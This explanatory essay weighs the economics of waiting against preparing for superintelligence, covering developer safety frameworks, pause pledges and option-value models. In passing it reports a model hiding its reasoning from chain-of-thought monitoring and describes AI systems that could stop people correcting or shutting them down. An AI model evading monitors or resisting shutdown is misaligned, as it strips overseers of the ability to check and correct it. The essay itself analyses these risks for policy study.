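# When to commit to a superintelligence safety plan: the value of waiting against the time needed to prepare

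## What it means to commit to a superintelligence safety plan

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI all called for a slower race towards it, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026). The newspaper defines superintelligence as AI that its creators can neither understand nor control. A definition based on capability alone is better because people still disagree about whether anyone could control such a system.

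A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model, even without the developer's consent. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. Safety researchers worry that it could leave people little time to react between generations.

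### What a safety plan contains

A safety plan is a stated sequence of measures, with people responsible for them and conditions for continuing or stopping, meant to get a developer or a state safely through the arrival of superintelligence. It needs to cover security, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's safeguards. It also needs alignment methods, a way to check that they worked, and a way to contain the system if they did not. It needs institutions that give someone the authority to order a halt and allow someone outside the company to verify that the halt took place. The conditions for continuing or stopping need to be clear enough that people can apply them when the time comes without first arguing about what they mean.

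Developers have left gaps in these last two parts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, the institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time, but neither has defined what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide.

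Some critics think a plan should also cover what people would do with an aligned superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." In his view, developers who only rule out handing the future over to AI have not answered that question.

A forecast differs from a plan because a reader can accept it without learning who should do what. For example, Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten, the Hindustan Times reports. A statement of principles is a little closer to a plan. In October 2025, the signatories of one such statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, but nobody has the job of meeting that condition.

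Safety frameworks are harder to tell apart from plans. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and safeguard the models it is about to train or release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains procedures for risk reports, rules for external review and an appendix on what the company will do depending on whether competitors hold back. It also has a section called "Frontier Safety Roadmap", so the boundary with a plan is not sharp. Still, the Future of Life Institute grades the two separately. It gave Anthropic a B- for its framework and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

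### Writing, publishing, spending and binding

Strictly speaking, committing to a plan means taking a step towards it that is hard to reverse. In arguments about timing, people use the word for at least four acts: writing a plan, publishing it, spending money and staff time on it, and binding oneself to it. Some of these are much harder to reverse than others, so it can be too early for one but not for another.

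Writing a plan down is the easiest commitment to revise. *The Checklist*, by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, lists the goals he thinks the company must reach for AI safety to succeed, with a chapter for each stage of AI progress. He tells readers to take the goals more seriously than the division into chapters. If the stages turn out differently, he can redraw them with some of his own time. Although he put the list online, Anthropic would not have to retract anything if he changed it. At worst, a premature draft wastes its author's effort, or perhaps colleagues get attached to it.

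Publishing a plan in the company's name is harder to undo, since the company has to correct itself in public, and by then rivals have read the plan. OpenAI published its approach to alignment research in a blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, disagreed with the approach, which they described as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But in a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up for them, they strongly supported the decision to publish and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. If outsiders can find the errors in a published plan, the likelihood that it contains errors is a poor reason to delay publishing it.

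A developer cannot fully recover the money and staff time it spends on a plan. For example, it might protect its model weights with isolated hardware, new access rules and a larger security team, then find that the threat has taken another form. It could reuse some of the equipment and most of the staff, but it would have lost the months they spent. The objection that it is too early to commit is therefore serious here, though it is weaker if many different plans would need the same defences. Outsiders can hardly tell which developers have begun, because companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting weights. The Future of Life Institute does not grade that spending for this reason.

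A binding commitment is meant to be hard to reverse, because a promise that its maker can drop without consequence reassures nobody. The best-known case is Anthropic's. In October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* restated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. One reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though he concedes that people could easily see it as "binding ourselves to the mast".

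The commitment was therefore less binding than it looked. Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's permission, though it lost trust by doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is an essay about how far the company broke its promises, and one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thinks the retreat has undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges. A law is harder to escape, because a developer that regrets a duty under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has to persuade legislators to change it.

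People who favor waiting and people who favor committing early may mean different things by "commit". Someone could think, without contradiction, that Anthropic bound itself too early in 2023 and that a developer without a written plan in 2026 is late. Objections to early commitment are strongest against binding pledges and expensive projects, and weakest against drafts.

### The case against waiting

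The critics' main evidence is the July 2026 Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The grades had changed little in half a year, as The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute concludes that the leading companies "lack credible plans to control" the technology they are developing. Even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the reviewers, calls the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment the Institute published with the grades.

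Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. A panel more sceptical of that risk might have given higher grades. The reviewers also relied on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not return, and the institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy. The Index is therefore good evidence that no developer has published a plan that convinces this panel, but weaker evidence that no developer has written one.

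The critics also argue that uncertainty does not excuse a developer from having a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares asked developers for a plan, "possibly a branching one", as Bensinger relays it. A developer that does not know whether its alignment methods will scale can write down what it will do in either case. Detail is useful too because readers can check whether a detailed plan is consistent, which they cannot do with an intention to work things out as the data come in.

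Timing also matters, because some safeguards take years to build and AI capabilities keep rising while people deliberate. Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him, Irving thinks the careful time for governments to slow the race was "sometime in the past", and the useful time to do it is now.

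### The premature-planning defence

Many defenders of waiting take the danger seriously. They argue (the premature-planning defence) that detailed superintelligence safety plans should wait until more is known, because a detailed plan written today would be wrong. Bowman takes this approach in *The Checklist*. He presents his goals as topics to cover "when setting our more detailed plans at each stage", and leaves the detail to people who will know which stage they have reached.

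The defence starts from the fact that researchers have no superintelligence to test a plan on. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that they can only refine their hypotheses on stand-ins for the real problem, so they have trouble telling whether they are making progress. At some point, a method that worked on AI systems too weak to seize control will have to work on systems strong enough to do it. The researchers who face that step will be able to experiment on models only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, while anyone who fills in the details today must reason from present models all the way up to superintelligence.

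Recent experience lends this some support. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and since 2024 developers have read that "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. A detailed plan from 2025 might well have relied on this. Then in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can fill its chain of thought with unrelated text and still answer correctly, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic's pause pledge also had an effect its drafters presumably did not intend. Reaching a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. GovAI lists this among the reasons for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now considers the whole strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

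A critic can read both episodes as reasons to commit. Astra's ability to hide its reasoning would have spoiled a plan that relied on reading it, but a branching plan would have included a next step for that case. Anthropic found the flaw in its policy by putting the policy into practice, which suggests that developers can learn some things only by committing to a plan.

Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, takes the defence furthest on whether plans should be binding. According to a summary by Robert Wiblin's team of a December 2025 interview, he argues that the safety community should stop chasing commitments and build up expert oversight and research that companies will use. Shah stresses in the transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, that he speaks only for himself. He also considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but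 unlikely. This fits with his argument about commitments, since the expected harm from lacking a plan is smaller if catastrophe is less likely. Krueger and Irving would probably reject his view of the risk before considering his argument about commitments.

Another reason for waiting is the hope that AI will do the planning. According to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment project aimed to create AI slightly better than humans at scientific research and have it find a plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), wants AI to help with safety research but writes of a similar scheme, "I don't think the plan above will work out as stated". As the defence predicts, this is a prominent plan that an informed reader expects to fail, but his doubt also weakens one reason for thinking that a better plan will turn up by itself.

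The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a plan. If a list of the core technical problems with candidate solutions is enough, Google DeepMind has a plan, since its researchers have published a paper of more than a hundred pages along those lines. Critics also want to know which solutions would still work for a superintelligence, and who would stop the work if none did. Agreeing on a definition would narrow the dispute but not end it, because someone would still have to decide when to appoint an owner, set a budget and adopt a binding condition. Both sides accept that people will know more later but have less time left to build anything. They disagree about whether what developers and governments would learn by waiting outweighs the preparation time they would lose.

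## The value of waiting to learn more

Economists' theory of when to keep a choice open began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner who can develop a natural area now or leave it alone for now. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn only later what the area was worth. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

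A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown future value with its average and compares the totals. This ignores the chance to decide again later. An owner who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year if new information shows that preservation is worth little, but one who develops it now cannot undo that choice. The conventional analysis therefore understates the value of preserving, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that it biases the decision towards developing at once.

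Quasi-option value is the size of this understatement. Let $B(d,\theta)$ be the future benefit of choice $d$ when the facts turn out to be $\theta$. An owner who will learn the facts first can pick the best choice for each case, and so expects $E[\max_d B(d,\theta)]$. An owner who will learn nothing has to pick one choice for all cases, and expects $\max_d E[B(d,\theta)]$. The difference is

$$\text{quasi-option value} = E[\max_d B(d,\theta)] - \max_d E[B(d,\theta)].$$

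It is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them and do no worse than before.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed a related idea for business investment. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a basic version, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall after the first period and then stay the same. If the firm builds now, it gets the first period's sales but cannot get its money back if the price falls. Waiting loses those sales but lets the firm see the new price before deciding whether to build. Waiting can therefore be better even when building now would make money on average. In simulations by McDonald and Siegel, it could be worth waiting until the benefits were twice the cost.

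### A worked example

Suppose that a safety plan costs 10, and that the developer cannot get the money back. The plan assumes that the danger takes a certain form, for instance that a dangerous model will give itself away in its chain of thought. The plan yields 30 if this is right, which has a probability of one half, and 0 otherwise. Committing now is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 - 10 = 5.$$

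Now suppose that the developer waits a year, learns which form the danger takes and pays only if the plan fits. This is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (30 - 10) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 10.$$

Waiting gains 5 on average, because in half of cases it keeps the developer from wasting 10 on a plan that does not fit.

Here the quasi-option value is 5, because a developer who waited a year and learned nothing would still have a plan worth 5. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the amount by which waiting beats the best now-or-never choice, is also 5. Fisher thought the two measures were always equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005) found flaws in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the decision maker has postponed, while Dixit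 and Pindyck's measure captures the net gain from postponing.

Suppose that, in the example, costs and benefits a year from now count for only 40 percent as much as they do today, which is an extreme discount. Waiting is then worth 4 and committing now is worth 5, so the developer should commit, even though the quasi-option value is still 2. Having something to learn is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann accuse another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, of confusing the value of learning with the net benefit of waiting. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

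The gain of 5 depends on four premises: the commitment is hard to reverse, the uncertainty is large, waiting reduces it, and the developer can still carry out the plan afterwards. The last premise depends on how long the plan takes to build. The table shows how the undiscounted gain changes when one of the other three weakens.

| Change to the example | Commit now | Wait a year | Gain from waiting |
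|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Developer recovers half the cost if the plan does not fit | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Plan fits with probability 0.9 | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Evidence after a year is right 80 percent of the time | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Evidence after a year is right 60 percent of the time | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The evidence in the last row would not change what the developer does, even though it is right 60 percent of the time, which is better than a coin toss. After bad news, the plan would still have a 40 percent chance of fitting, which makes it worth 2, so the developer would still go ahead.

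### Risk aversion, information and procrastination

The example uses only average payoffs, so a developer who did not mind risk at all would still wait. A developer who did mind risk might wait or commit now, depending on whether it was more afraid of wasting the 10 or of having no plan. People often hear "keep your options open" as advice to be cautious, partly because "option value" has a second meaning. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains that environmental economists also use the term for the gap between what people would pay in advance for something uncertain and the average benefit they would get from it. This gap reflects people's attitudes to risk and can be negative.

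Option value is also different from the value of information alone. If the developer has already spent the 10 and then learns that the danger takes another form, it is too late to save the money. In Fisher's account, postponing has value only because the decision maker learns something, and what they learn has value only because they can still change course. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If a study could settle the matter this month, that is a good reason to pay for the study, but no reason to delay the plan for a year.

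Procrastination is harder to rule out, because a developer who is waiting for evidence looks much like one who is avoiding a decision from the outside. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which is about firms adopting AI, offers one way to tell them apart. Tewari wants a firm that runs a trial to name one observable condition that would lead to full deployment and another that would make it give up. He warns that without such an "exercise rule", the trial can become a recurring expense.

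The same test applies to waiting. The developer in the example can say what it expects to learn (the form of the danger), when it will learn it (in a year), and what it will do in each case (pay or not pay). A developer that says it is too early, and would say so again next year whatever happened, does not have an option in the economists' sense. Anthropic and OpenAI come close to failing this test when they endorse a conditional pause without defining what would trigger it.

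### Is a commitment costly to reverse?

The value of waiting depends on the commitment. A developer gains almost nothing by putting off a draft. With a security project, the gain from waiting falls by half if the developer can recover half of what it spent. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for large projects that serve only one plan.

Applying the theory to safety plans also raises a more basic problem. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the irreversible act was developing the land, and the owner kept options open by leaving it alone. The closest equivalent in AI is arguably building superintelligence, rather than preparing for it. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), applies the idea this way. It models a technology that a firm can scale up but not back down, with AI as one of its examples. Restraint now is valuable in this model because it keeps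 open the choice to stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. On this reading, option value is a reason to slow down AI development and gives little support to postponing a safety plan.

A defender of waiting could reply that both acts are hard to reverse, so both belong in the calculation. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. A government that waits avoids spending money it could never recover on emission controls, but warming continues in the meantime. When both choices have irreversible effects, the theory no longer favors waiting by default.

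### Is the uncertainty large?

Few people would deny that the danger from superintelligence is uncertain. Even Hubinger and Shah, who both work on safety at frontier developers, disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. People who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about what form it would take.

Uncertainty adds to the value of waiting only if resolving it could change the decision. Tewari proves a version of this for his model, in which a wider spread of outcomes strictly raises the value of waiting only when some outcomes fall on each side of the point where the firm's decision would change. If every plausible danger calls for well-protected model weights, uncertainty about which danger is coming is no reason to delay protecting them. That uncertainty matters much more when choosing between alignment methods, since a method that deals with one kind of failure may do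 nothing about another.

There is also no good way to put a number on the value of waiting. The probability of one half in the example is made up, and nobody has a well-founded equivalent for superintelligence. The OECD thinks the framework can still be useful without known probabilities, because waiting may reveal something about them. That seems fair, but it means people can use the theory to see what the decision depends on, not to work out how much a year of waiting is worth.

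### Does waiting reduce the uncertainty?

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible project. Learning is "independent" when the information does not depend on going ahead, as when biologists study the medicinal uses of plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. Learning is "dependent" when the information comes only from going ahead with at least part of the project. For example, an oil company probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting applies to independent learning. The case for some development now is stronger when people can learn only by developing.

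A developer that waits to commit to a safety plan can learn from outside research, its rivals' mistakes and governments' decisions. But someone has to do the research, and if every developer waits for the others, there will be less to learn from. Waiting also helps less with some practical questions, such as whether staff would obey an order to halt a training run, or whether researchers can still do their jobs when the weights sit on isolated hardware. A developer can think about these questions for years and learn less than it would from trying. Anthropic, for example, found the flaw in its pause pledge by operating under it.

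The hardest questions are about superintelligence itself, and time may teach us very little about them unless AI also becomes more capable. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, in which time passes while the technology stays at the same scale, from learning by doing, in which someone scales it up and observes the results. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while scaling it up risks irreversibly reaching a dangerous scale. Their model also allows for facts that can be learned only through a combination of the two, such as a side effect that appears after a technology has been used at a certain scale for long enough.

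A developer that postpones its safety plan while training ever stronger models is not waiting in this sense, because it is learning about AI by doing and accepting the risk involved. It also learns very little about how its plan would work. The September 2026 lesson about chain of thought came from a new model rather than from the passage of time. Stronger models might also make safety research more productive, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that waiting for them leaves earlier hazards unaddressed.

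So the third premise holds for only some parts of a plan. Even for those parts, the evidence has to be good enough to change the decision. A year of experiments on present models may well help developers learn which alignment methods work, but if they can infer little about superintelligence from the results, those results could be closer to the last row of the table than the first.

### Waiting or piloting

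Even if people can learn only by trying, they may not have to try everything at once. Fisher and Hanemann note that the right amount of development depends on how quickly the returns to further trials diminish. A small trial is enough if it reveals most of what there is to know.

Tewari builds this into a model with three choices. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Its surplus from using AI is $Akm$, where $A$ is the importance of the task, $k$ is the firm's own skill and $m$ is the quality of the AI available. Full deployment has an unrecoverable cost $I$. A firm that waits sees next period's AI, of quality $M$, and deploys only if this is profitable, so with a discount factor $\delta$ the value of waiting is

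$$W = \delta E[\max(Ak_0M - I,\, 0)].$$

A pilot costs $p$ and raises the firm's skill from $k_0$ to $k_0 + \ell$ before it makes the same decision:

$$P = -p + \delta E[\max(A(k_0+\ell)M - I,\, 0)].$$

The pilot is at least as good as waiting if and only if the skill it builds raises the expected value of the later decision by at least $p$. A firm cannot get this skill just by waiting for better AI.

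Deploying now earns money immediately, but the installed system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. In one of Tewari's illustrations, AI is expected to improve from 1 to 1.8, and the installed system gets a fifth of that improvement. A pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098, so a pilot is the best choice. If the installed system gets four fifths of the improvement instead, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the different cases, not to estimate values for any real firm.

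Suppose, in the earlier example, that the developer learns nothing by waiting but can run a pilot, at a cost of 2, that reveals which form the danger takes. Running the pilot is worth 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 5 for waiting or committing immediately. If waiting would reveal the answer anyway, the pilot needs some other benefit to justify its cost. For example, staff might learn from it how to build the full plan for 6 instead of 10. This raises the value of the later decision from 10 to 12, so the pilot is worth running at a cost of up to 2. The second case is closer to Tewari's model, where pilots build skill rather than reveal facts.

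A frontier developer could run a pilot by rehearsing a halt on one training run or isolating the weights of a single model. Tewari advises favoring pilots whose lessons will still apply when the model changes. By that standard, a halt rehearsal looks like a better pilot than a monitor for one model's chain of thought.

But his paper is about ordinary firms adopting AI, and he works at an investment firm that may hold investments in the field. In his model, firms don't affect AI progress, and a firm that never deploys AI loses nothing. A frontier developer helps drive that progress and may lose a great deal if it never adopts a safety plan. For superintelligence, the case for piloting early is therefore stronger than the case for committing late.

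### Who argues for waiting

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, has proposed a fixed period for learning. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he suggests a federal law that would stop states for three years from enacting AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, would still apply to AI, as would the common law. Ball argues that Americans are deeply divided about what AI is and should become, and do not need to settle every question now. He also expects detailed government rules on frontier risks to cause more problems than they solve.

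Ball does not want developers to delay their own safety work. His law would permanently require those with large research budgets to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. It would cover Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. The proposal also has an end date, so it looks more like an option than procrastination.

The strongest objection to Ball's proposal is that it would prevent learning that comes only from trying laws out. Three years without new state laws on these subjects would produce court cases and company disclosures, but little evidence of how such laws work. A legislature can also repeal a bad law, so passing one is easier to reverse than clearing a forest. Ball's best answer is that conflicting state laws would do harm before anyone repealed them.

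Developers argue instead for learning through gradual deployment. OpenAI has long argued that releasing systems in steps lets people adapt and lets the company find problems while the stakes are still fairly low. Some learning does depend on deployment, since a developer probably could not discover every misuse in a laboratory. But a safeguard that works on today's models may fail on one strong enough to seize control, and that failure might leave no chance to correct it. Smaller steps help only if failures give some warning before they become catastrophic. Incentives are also a problem, because in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the firm that decides how fast to scale may capture an outsized share of the gains or bear too little of the harm.

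Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient than take drastic measures against a speculative danger. If they are right, there is plenty of time to learn, and an expensive plan for superintelligence may prove unnecessary.

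The argument that slow adoption gives developers more time to prepare is weakest where danger does not depend on wide adoption. A developer could use AI to build more capable successors in its own laboratories long before hospitals or law firms had changed how they work. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give the developer no extra time.

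## Irreversible mistakes of acting late and of acting early

Postponing a safety plan may close off some of an AI developer's choices, because some of the losses it could suffer in the meantime are permanent. By contrast, a landowner who leaves a natural area alone for a year gives up some income but keeps every choice open.

Theft of model weights is the clearest case. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and better security afterwards protects only later models. A stolen model becomes outdated, so the theft may matter little after a few years if the thief only runs it. It matters more if the thief trains the model further or uses it to build successors.

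Losing control of an AI system could be worse. If a system can stop people from correcting it or switching it off, they can no longer apply the safeguard they postponed. They may not even be able to use what they learned from the failure.

The earlier example of a plan that costs 10, and yields 30 if it fits the danger, left out the risk of a permanent loss while waiting. Committing now was worth 5 and waiting a year was worth 10. Suppose a plan adopted now would work immediately, but with probability $q$ a permanent loss during the year of waiting makes the plan worthless. Waiting is then worth $10(1-q)$, so committing now is better only if $q$ is above one half. But if the plan fits with probability 0.9, committing now is worth 17 and waiting is worth $18(1-q)$, so committing now is better even if $q$ is only 6 percent. A developer can therefore accept much more risk while waiting to choose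 a specialised safeguard than while delaying one that would help against almost any danger.

### What acting early can cost

Acting early can also do lasting damage. The developer in the example cannot recover money spent on the wrong plan, but it drops the plan once it learns that the plan does not fit. A real developer that has hired people, built tools and staked its reputation on one alignment method may keep using that method even after the evidence is against it. This lock-in wastes some of the value of learning as well as the original money.

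In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways in which pausing AI development could go wrong. People who see no benefit from a premature pause may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or states. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but a pause that uses up public support would be hard to repeat.

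Rules can backfire even when companies obey them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator brings the product to safety level $\beta_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $\beta_1$. Safer products earn more revenue, $r\beta_1$, of which the creator gets a share $\delta$. In the simplest version, their profits are

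$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2.$$

Let $r = 4$, $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $c_0 = c_1 = 1$. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, the creator can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 anyway. The creator's profit then rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.8.

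Stricter rules for both companies work better. If the creator has to reach 1.2 and the specialist 2.4, safety rises to 2.4 and each company earns 3.36. Neither would do this alone, because the other would get half of the revenue from its extra effort. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists can backfire in a wide range of settings, if the creator would otherwise invest in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

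The model is not about timing. It is an argument against early rules only if legislators who act early tend to write weaker rules or target the wrong companies. That is plausible, since they know less, but the model is as much a reason for them to write strict rules as to wait.

### How learning can favor acting now

Climate policy also has irreversible costs whether countries act early or late, because money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover and carbon already in the air is hard to remove. Expecting to learn more about the climate can therefore be a reason to do either less or more now.

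Suppose a developer can spend 1 now on groundwork that will save it 1.5 if it later carries out its plan. If it expects to learn nothing, it will carry out the plan regardless, so the groundwork is worthwhile. If it expects to learn whether the plan fits, it will carry out the plan only half the time. The groundwork then saves 0.75 on average, less than the 1 spent on it, so the prospect of learning is a reason to do less groundwork now.

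Now suppose the developer can spend 1 unit preparing to build stronger defences for its weights, but the threat does not look serious enough to justify building them. If the developer expects to learn nothing, it will never build them and the preparation is useless. But if there is an even chance of learning that the threat is serious, and the preparation would then save 4 units, preparing is worth 2 units on average. That is more than it costs, so in this case the prospect of learning is a reason to prepare now.

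Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general condition for whether expecting to learn more justifies more or less early action. Let $m(\pi)$ be the value of a little more early action if the decision maker later puts the probability of danger at $\pi$. Someone who expects to learn should value that action at $E[m(\pi)]$, and someone who does not should value it at $m(E[\pi])$. If $m$ is convex, learning favors more early action, and if it is concave, learning favors less. In practice, the answer depends on whether news makes the decision maker more or less likely to need the early action.

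In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), Charles Kolstad compared two things climate policy can't reverse, past emissions and money spent on pollution control. The permanence of emissions affects today's decision only if a government might later want to push emissions below zero to make up for them. Otherwise it can compensate with deeper cuts. The government is more likely to wish it could undo its spending on pollution control, so the prospect of learning more tends to favor doing less now.

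Alistair Ulph and David Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even a simple climate model fails to meet Epstein's condition, so it is often unclear whether the prospect of learning favors higher or lower emissions now. They found that it clearly favors lower emissions in one case, when being unable to remove past emissions would constrain a government even without learning.

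Robert Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, found that greater uncertainty raised the threshold for adopting a policy. In his model, adopting the policy commits society to a large cost all at once, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. This is a good argument for waiting when damage builds up gradually.

The climate results are a much weaker argument for postponing the protection of model weights. A thief could copy the weights in one night, and no later effort would undo the theft. This resembles Kolstad's case of wanting negative emissions. The results apply better to the choice between alignment methods, as long as the developer can still switch methods before it builds a dangerous system.

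### The option to build superintelligence later

The argument for postponing a safety plan had four premises: the commitment is hard to reverse, the uncertainty is large, waiting reduces that uncertainty, and the developer can still act afterwards. All four also apply to building superintelligence. Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on technology speed limits already suggested that building it was the closer match to developing the land.

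Building superintelligence is at least as hard to reverse as preparing for it, because people may be unable to shut it down afterwards.

It is very uncertain whether superintelligence will be safe or escape control. This matters to the decision because a safe superintelligence could do enormous good, but nobody should build one that will escape control.

Waiting may not reduce the uncertainty here, just as it may not for safety plans. But anyone who expects another year of research to show which plan to adopt should also expect it to show something about whether building is safe.

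Humanity as a whole can still build superintelligence after a delay, since the knowledge will not disappear. But a safeguard finished after the system it was meant to control may be useless.

Anyone who uses option value to defend postponing a plan therefore has at least as good a reason to postpone building superintelligence. They could reject this conclusion by showing that one of the premises fails for building. Economists disagree about how much people learn by waiting, Bostrom counts the people who would die before superintelligence could help them, and David Tan argues that competition takes away a developer's chance to build later.

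### Learning before or through adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people can learn about the harms of a technology without adopting it. In its model, each sector of the economy can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. A sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

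Gradual adoption is then best, starting with the sectors where harm would be smallest and speeding up as the danger comes to look less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities, faster progress can justify slower adoption. Faster progress makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly.

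Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and greater use makes discovery more likely. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, gives the effect on jobs as one example of something that is hard to assess without real deployment.

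Being able to stop using AI if it proves harmful can make quick adoption worthwhile. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 35 percent chance it also does harm of 3 in each, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Full adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then stop using it, the second period adds 0.585 on average, for a total expected gain of 0.535.

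If people cannot stop using AI once they adopt it, full adoption loses 0.095 on average over both periods. Adopting about 46 percent gains 0.089, because people may discover the harm before they adopt the rest. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution, but they disagree about whether people can get the evidence they need without adopting AI first.

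Gans is probably right about many ordinary harms, since a laboratory cannot reproduce a labor market. His argument is much less reassuring for superintelligence, because the first clear sign of harm might be the catastrophe itself. Neither model was designed for this case. Both subtract damage from economic benefits, which Acemoglu and Lensman note may be wrong for existential risk.

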